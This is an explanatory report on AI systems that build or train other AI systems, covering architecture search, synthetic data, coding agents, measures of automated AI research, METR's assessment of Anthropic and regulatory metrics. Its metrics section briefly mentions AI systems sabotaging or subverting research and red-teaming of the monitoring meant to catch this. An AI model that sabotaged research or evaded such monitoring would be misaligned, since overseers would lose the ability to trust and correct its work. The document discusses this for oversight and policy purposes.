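# AI systems that design or train other AI systems, and whether the law should class them as high risk

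## How can an AI system design or train another AI system?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI systems to make other AI systems. These systems search for designs, write training data, edit training code and grade the results. An AI system that people use to design, train, improve or evaluate another AI system can be called an *AI-building system*, though the term has no legal standing. The term covers both a tuning service that a lender rents and experiments in which groups of AI programs plan and train the model that will replace them. Whether the law should class AI-building systems as high risk depends a good deal on what they do and how much people still decide. In the European Union, a high-risk classification brings duties before and after sale.

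A *model* is a trained network. It consists of numbers called *weights*, often billions of them, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, and uses the result of each step in the next.

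### How developers make a model

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are built in a fairly standard sequence of stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by a team at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, documents one such model in enough detail to follow.

The team began with the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts connect, and settled on 32 layers and about 7.39 billion weights. To decide how far back in a text each layer should reach, the team briefly trained six candidates on eight chips and kept the one that processed text fastest while predicting it as well as the standard layout did.

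The team then had to clean the data, which included web pages, scientific papers, program code and mathematics, and decide how much of each to use. Testing mixtures at full size would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model of 0.3 billion weights on candidate mixtures and adjusted the mixtures based on the model's scores. The final corpus for general training contained about 4.2 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

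*Training* sets the weights. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and the cycle repeats through the whole corpus. This takes *computing power*, or compute: specialised chips running in parallel. A single run can last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

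After general training, ZGCM-1 trained for a shorter period on about 600 billion tokens of text with more reasoning and more records of tool use. The next stage is *fine-tuning*, in which a model trains on worked examples of the behaviour its makers want. Many developers add a feedback stage, in which the model's answers are scored and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, developers test the model on *benchmarks* (standard sets of problems with a scoring rule) and decide whether to release it.

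*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government and universities. It divides the daily work of AI development staff between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, hunt bugs and build datasets. The report also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, with engineering the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.

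The ZGCM-1 team used AI agents throughout the project, and nine of the core contributors rated how independently the agents had worked. They rated the agents as more independent in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in architecture and the design of learning algorithms, which relied more on human judgement. These self-assessments are thin evidence because they come from a few people on one project, but they are consistent with the ladder.

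### Four degrees of automation

An AI system can do a small or large part of the work at any stage. Four cases show this range, ordered by how much people still decide.

| Degree | Case | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | An AutoML service tunes a lender's credit model | Tries settings and designs, keeps the best | The options, the data, the measure of success |
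| Assistance | A large model writes training data for a small one | Produces material for a project that people run | Each step, and what to do with the output |
| Delegated project | A coding agent edits a laboratory's training code | Plans and carries out work towards a set goal | The goal, the scoring, whether to use the result |
| Closed loop | A team of agents trains a successor model | Plans the experiments, trains the successor, judges it | Little beyond resources and permission |

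The line between assisting with a project and running one is blurry in practice. A coding agent is assisting when an engineer reads its every edit, but the same agent is running a project when it is left to pursue a target on a computing cluster over a weekend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a finer scale of six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). It also distinguishes between carrying out work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. This distinction matters because a company can hand over nearly all the execution while its staff keep making the decisions.

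### Search inside limits that people set

The oldest method is hyperparameter search, which doesn't require a language model. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that someone fixes before a training run, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. The search trains the model many times with different settings and keeps the version that scores best on data held back from training. *AutoML*, short for automated machine learning, packages this kind of search as a product.

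A lender, for example, can use an automated service to build a model that predicts loan default. Its analysts upload records of past loans and choose a measure of accuracy. The service tries several types of model under many settings and returns the one that scores best on that measure. Better services save time by using the results so far to choose the next trial. Both kinds of service search only the options that their programmers defined in advance.

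Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, objected that most such methods search only configurations of a fixed length, and so struggle to produce a network's whole structure. The two researchers, then at Google Brain, put a neural network in charge of the proposals. They started from the observation that one can write a network's structure as a string of choices: filters three pixels high in this layer, five pixels wide in the next, and so on. Their search ran as a loop:

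1. A small network, the controller, generates a string that describes a design.
2. Software builds a "child" network to that design and trains it.
3. The child's accuracy on held-back images becomes a score.
4. The score adjusts the controller's weights, and the controller proposes again.

The adjustment uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Write $a_t$ for the controller's $t$-th choice in a design, $R_k$ for the score of the $k$-th design in a batch of $m$, and $b$ for a running average of earlier scores. The controller's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

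$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b).$$

Training makes every choice that led to a design a little more probable if the design scores above average ($R_k-b$ is positive), and less probable if it scores below.

Zoph and Le ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, training 800 child networks at once on 800 graphics chips. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says the run took two weeks and credits it with the field's modern revival. After 12,800 designs, the researchers took the best one, tuned a few of its settings by ordinary grid search and trained it fully. Their best model misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points less than the previous best model of a similar kind, and ran about 5% faster.

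The gain in accuracy was tiny for the resources it took. The controller's size is more telling, because it shows that an AI system can be far less capable than the systems it builds. The controller had two layers of 35 units each and designed networks with millions of weights.

People also limited the designs the controller could propose. For each layer, it could choose among four filter heights, four filter widths and four filter counts. Those 64 combinations allow about 69 billion six-layer designs, before counting optional links between layers. However, the controller could not propose a kind of layer outside the options people had given it.

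### Models that write the lessons and mark the answers

Language models can also produce the data that another model trains on. Suppose a developer wants a small model that answers tax questions cheaply. The developer can prompt a large model for a few hundred thousand questions with worked answers, filter out the bad ones (often with another model), and train the small model on the rest. Developers call such data *synthetic data*.

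*Distillation* aims to pass the abilities of a large model, the teacher, on to a small one, the student. In its strict form, the student trains to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. Training minimises $-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$, where $v$ ranges over every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher would have picked, because they also show which alternatives came close. A looser form uses only the teacher's written output, so anyone with ordinary access to the teacher can try it.

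*ZGCM-1* compares seven small models on 14 reasoning benchmarks. One is a version of the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3 that was trained on output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its average rank was 2.57, against 3.14 for the standard Qwen3 of the same size (lower is better). The two versions also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much training on DeepSeek-R1's output helped.

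AI can also replace the people who give feedback. In the older method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a scoring model, then train the main model to earn high scores. Developers can instead give a large language model (LLM) written instructions about what makes an answer good and have it compare the answers. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Toner and colleagues found it in use at massive scale for filtering training data, safety training and grading solutions. People still write the instructions but read only a sample of the verdicts.

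Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. A model can make many attempts at these tasks and train on the ones that succeed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The method needs a steady supply of practice tasks with automatic scoring, known as environments, and AI now builds those too. One employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made by hand.

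### AlphaEvolve: generate, test, select

Language models can also write the programs that do the training. For example, Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent, also called AlphaEvolve, that has improved the training of the models it runs on.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer starts a run by supplying instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. Language models then propose changes to the program. The system compiles each new version, runs it through the evaluator, ranks the results, and stores only the best correct programs in a database, which it uses to write the next round of prompts. The selection rules keep some variety among the programs so that one early success does not displace all the others. Google DeepMind used its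 fast Gemini Flash model to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to produce fewer, better ones.

One target was a *kernel*, a small routine that chips run repeatedly during training. This one multiplies large tables of numbers by splitting them into pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them. The kernel ran 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could save little overall. AlphaEvolve saved more of engineers' time, replacing weeks of expert work on such a kernel with days of automated experiments. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and a way to simplify a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

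AlphaEvolve searches a far larger space than Zoph and Le's controller, since it can propose any program that runs. People now constrain the search by writing the evaluator that scores those programs, instead of listing the options, and a good evaluator is hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the search towards valid solutions.

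### Agents that take on whole projects

A coding agent receives a request in plain language, reads the existing code, changes it, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, without keeping a database of competing programs. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how coding agents came into use inside one laboratory. Until 2023 people wrote all the code. They then began to paste in snippets from chatbots. By 2025 agents were editing whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code for hours and delegating parts of the work to other agents.

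Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task is narrow, with the goal and the checks fixed in advance, and a small unoptimised program has far more room for improvement than a leading laboratory's code, so these results do not mean that a full-scale training run has become 52 times cheaper.

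In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a research problem from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The scoring measured how much of a gap the agents closed,

$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

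Delegating research to AI agents seems to work best when someone has already turned the goal into a score. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the research questions behind unpublished human papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build what they needed to run experiments, but they were poor at deciding what evidence would settle the question and at recognising when an approach had failed.

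### The closed loop

In a closed loop, AI would also choose the intermediate goals, train the new model and judge whether it is an improvement. Parts of this already exist. *RSI-Master* (2026) presents an agent that receives a target model, a capability to improve and some computing power. The agent looks for the model's weaknesses, devises training strategies, runs experiments, keeps records that link these steps, and delivers a retrained model. The model's score rose from 16.05 to 32.20 on a benchmark of legal exam questions and from 7.00 to 22.20 on one of physics problems. On seven of thirteen benchmarks, the retrained model also beat the instruction-tuned version of the target model. The loop was not closed, because a person picked the capability and the retrained model did not take over the agent's job.

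An informal test shows how easy the mechanical part of training a model has become. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI system to train from scratch the largest language model its computing environment allowed. The system did so from a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, which Conitzer attributes largely to the small number of chips available to an ordinary user. He adds that the exercise does not show that AI can supply radically new ideas.

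A company that set a team of agents to train a successor model would provide the many chips, the access to its best unreleased model, and the permission that Conitzer lacked. In late 2026, people at the leading companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important go/no-go decisions, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover. Those decisions include whether to approve an expensive training run and whether to release a model.

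### Building another system, changing oneself, supplying a tool

Researchers have built self-improving programs that rewrite their own code. *Dalek* (2026) describes several. One, called STOP, is a program that improves other programs and is given its own code to improve. Its average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 did the rewriting, and fell with weaker models. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that edits its own code repository to produce new versions, tests them on coding problems, and builds further versions from an archive of the results. Another design, Hyperagents, also makes the editing procedure itself editable.

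STOP changes only the program around the underlying model, not the model's weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that builders of software agents now commonly use the term this way, for a loop that improves prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen. The gains can be modest. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatically rewriting this surrounding software did not consistently beat letting the model use more computation on each problem, given equal budgets.

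An AI system that trains a successor produces new weights, and so a separate model that someone can copy, sell or run alongside the old one. Agents that train a successor would not alter themselves. The "self" in "self-improvement" refers to the process as a whole, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in this purely structural sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that a loop of improvement can run through agents, people, automated graders and hardware, without any single program rewriting its own code.

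The company that supplies an AI-building system may not be the one that uses it. Google Cloud, for example, offers AlphaEvolve to outside businesses. If a customer uses it to improve the training code for its own model, Google has supplied the AI-building system, but the customer runs it and gets the improved model. Similarly, the lender runs an AutoML service that an outside firm wrote, and the resulting scores affect the lender's applicants.

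General-purpose systems are harder to classify under any rule that depends on what a product is for. Conitzer asked a general assistant to build a language model. The assistant wasn't sold for that purpose, but it was an AI-building system while it carried out his request.

### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described machines designing better machines in 1965, long before the technology existed. In the core of his argument, which Salvaggio quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent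 Machine*, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use. In a passage from the collection of his quotations at organism.earth, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, but later writers looked for a lower starting point. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, in writings from 2001 and 2007, with the idea of a "seed AI" whose improvements increase its capacity to improve further. It also describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*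 (2015) distinguishes such a system by whether it "gets better at getting better". The lender's tuning service fails this test because it stays the same however many credit models it produces. AlphaEvolve passes to a small degree, because a slightly cheaper Gemini makes it slightly cheaper to train the next Gemini, on which the next AlphaEvolve will run.

"Recursive self-improvement" has since become a company goal, and its meaning has broadened. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that some leading companies apply the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which would already count under the looser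 definition. Toner and colleagues note that some observers consider using AI tools in work that people direct just as mundane as replacing paper with a digital spreadsheet. Anthropic uses the strict definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point.

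## How much of AI development do AI systems do now?

Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By September it had passed 90%, according to an October 2026 Infobae report on Anthropic's securities filing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

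Companies have started to publish figures on AI development beyond coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To lead a task, the AI must complete most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues report that the AI at least "collaborated", a lower level on the scale, in over 90% of the work.

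Anthropic's own models did the rating, so any bias toward overrating Claude's part in a task would inflate the 26%. But a constant bias would distort that figure more than the trend, which is steep. The definition is also fairly loose, since the supervising person has to approve the work but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, doesn't have to understand it.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents run and dividing by eight. That makes about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The measure counts only running time, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a serious bug.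 Use also varies widely between researchers. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's daily use cost over $600, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have a system that sets its own research questions.

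### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

With AI, engineers produce more code, including code that nobody would have paid a person to write. By the second quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer at Anthropic had risen eightfold, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The securities filing put the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, but nobody claims that Anthropic's research goes 45 times faster. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because so much of the extra code has little value.

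The work that AI does not speed up also limits the total gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. The whole goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the working time goes $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

With $p=0.8$, $S$ can never exceed 5, even if AI does its part instantly.

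The share $p$ refers to time, so statistics on how much code AI writes are easy to misread. If a team spends 40% of its time writing code, and AI writes all of that code ten times faster, the team as a whole goes only about 1.6 times faster. It still needs as long as before to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and discuss the results.

Speeding up labour does not speed up progress by the same factor either, because experiments also need computing power. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The post called that very unlikely, and gave a guess that even a fivefold speed-up of labour would only double the rate of progress.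 If that relation is a power law, the 3.6-fold speed-up in the example above would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Company surveys that ask staff how much faster they work with AI are poor evidence of the actual speedup. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed one such survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such surveys.

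### How long a task can a model finish?

For its best-known measure, which doesn't rely on self-reports, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

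A horizon of 27 hours measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, and a model may finish such a task much sooner. The model also fails half of these tasks, so the figure does not mean that a company can leave it alone for 27 hours and trust the result. Estimates near the top of the range are also rough. In early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The November update added more long tasks.

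METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of the job of METR's own researchers. METR employees judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar result in a November 2026 trial, which gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

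These results fit the company figures. AI writes nearly all the code, where tests can catch many mistakes, but leads only about a quarter of the research, where someone often has to judge whether a result means anything. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A time horizon measures what a model can do on a test. METR sent staff to Anthropic to learn whether AI speeds up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

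METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then:

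| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were then, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation.

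METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That figure covers only the increase in speed. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI accounts for about 80% of the added half, or 40% of current progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

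Reasoning training, rather than help from AI agents, may explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies started to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this first acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no jump in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later.

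The explanation fits the public record well, including the smaller acceleration that METR found across all developers. It conflicts with METR's 80%, but outsiders cannot see most of the grounds for that number. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public evidence for an acceleration in benchmark scores is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused most of it.

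Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

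### OpenAI's loss record

Benchmark scores come from finished models. A company can also measure a model straight after general training, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, by its *pretraining loss*. This is the average error when the model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Lower is better. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

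In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

No fixed rate converts a fall in loss into useful ability, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that AI is becoming more useful seven times faster. The record also doesn't show who or what produced the improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that people did most of the work and that the results arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, when the curve bends, it finished a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman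 described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Less than a year of data exists after the bend, which is too little to show whether this explanation is right. A backlog of research would run out, however, so a steep fall that lasted through 2027 would be evidence against it.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December 5 on why neither ECI nor a second capability index, MCI, shows a matching break. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, so a better base model need not get a proportionally better score. A day earlier, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan warned that loss leaves out reinforcement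 learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

### What a regulator could ask companies to report

All these measures depend on what companies choose to publish or let evaluators see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set that covers the extent of automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. The main ones are below, with what a regulator could learn from each.

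| Metric | What it counts | What a regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on test tasks from AI research | Which jobs AI may soon take over, and whether it helps safety research as much as other research |
| Randomised trials | Performance of AI systems and people in controlled comparisons | Whether high test scores become real gains at work |
| Compute efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a given result | How fast software improves, apart from bigger chip budgets |
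| Staff surveys | Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Rough differences between teams, at low cost |
| High-stakes decisions | Use of AI in the most consequential research decisions | How much people still decide |
| Researcher time | Hours that people spend on each activity | Whether staff have moved from doing the work to checking it, or to neither |
| Oversight retrospectives | Past defects, their severity and who reviewed them | How often errors escape review, and for how long |
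| Oversight red-teaming | Detection of an AI system that testers direct to sabotage research | Whether monitoring works against deliberate subversion |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases in which AI undermined the research process | How often controls fail in practice |
| Headcount | Number of human researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff, and how many remain to supervise |
| Compute distribution | Computing power by type of use | Whether safety work and AI researchers get more or less of it |
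| Capital share | Spending on machines as a share of the research budget | How far a company now buys computation in place of labour |
| Permission lists | Actions open to AI systems | How much damage an AI system could do before anyone intervened |

Several of these numbers are misleading when read alone. A company may cut researchers to save money, and its capital share rises whenever chips get more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want the numbers read together. If a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-written work, a regulator would have good reason to worry. The paper's central idea is the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. It can also narrow the gap, because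 agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

Some of this data is commercially sensitive. The paper suggests that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. The promising candidates it lists for this are data on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and compute distribution from public sources.

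Anthropic now voluntarily reports how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Independent checks are harder to get. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Bodkin and colleagues find that none of the proposed or published metrics measures whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. The closest is the rate at which people step in, but a researcher may step in because a run has crashed, without knowing what the code does. The metrics also have no set value that counts as too much, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a legal threshold on them.

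### Salvaggio's criticism

Salvaggio doubts that METR's assessment shows recursive self-improvement is any closer, partly because of doubts about METR's independence. Salvaggio describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, calls the report "commissioned" by Anthropic, and notes that it appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public. METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, so "commissioned" suggests a paid relationship that did not exist. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish is a more serious problem and gives Salvaggio solid grounds for suspicion.

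The technical objection is that benchmarks contain only problems that can be put on a test. Companies now train models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which raises scores on such tasks but does not show that models are getting better at the other things self-improvement would need. METR's own results largely support this objection, since its estimate covers only well-specified tasks and its staff found no use for the tests that models designed.

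But the objection is limited, because much of AI development is well specified. Engineers can measure whether a training program runs faster or a model predicts text better, so AI could speed up much of the work while remaining bad at philosophy. Salvaggio's explanation, better test-taking, also does not directly account for the progress in OpenAI's loss record, because the company measures loss before it trains a model on checkable tasks. That progress may have come from people, as gw argues.

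Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Agents that run on copies of the same model share the same training, and Salvaggio argues that without fresh input, a loop of such agents would converge on ever more similar tasks, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Something outside the loop has to supply a signal about what counts as better. People currently supply much of it, so the word "self" exaggerates what happens at Anthropic or OpenAI. This doesn't undermine the measured speed-up, since a company whose staff choose the problems and throw out the bad results can still double its pace with AI doing much of the rest. The figures available so far can't be used to test the prediction about convergence, because they all come from processes that involve people.

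## Could AI that improves AI make progress speed up on its own?

If AI has helped Anthropic double its pace, the company might just stay at the new pace. Progress would speed up on its own only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, with no extra chips or staff. Chan and colleagues use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for a strong version of this, in which years of advances arrive within months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

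### How the loop works

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do research work that people do now.
2. A company runs many copies of them, which adds to its research labour.
3. The added labour finds better algorithms, training data and code.
4. With better software, the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and research labour grows again.

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI running on OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that the chips can generate by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used per run on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computation as today's systems, but it might need far more at first. Forethought's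 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of that system would do the work of only a few thousand people.

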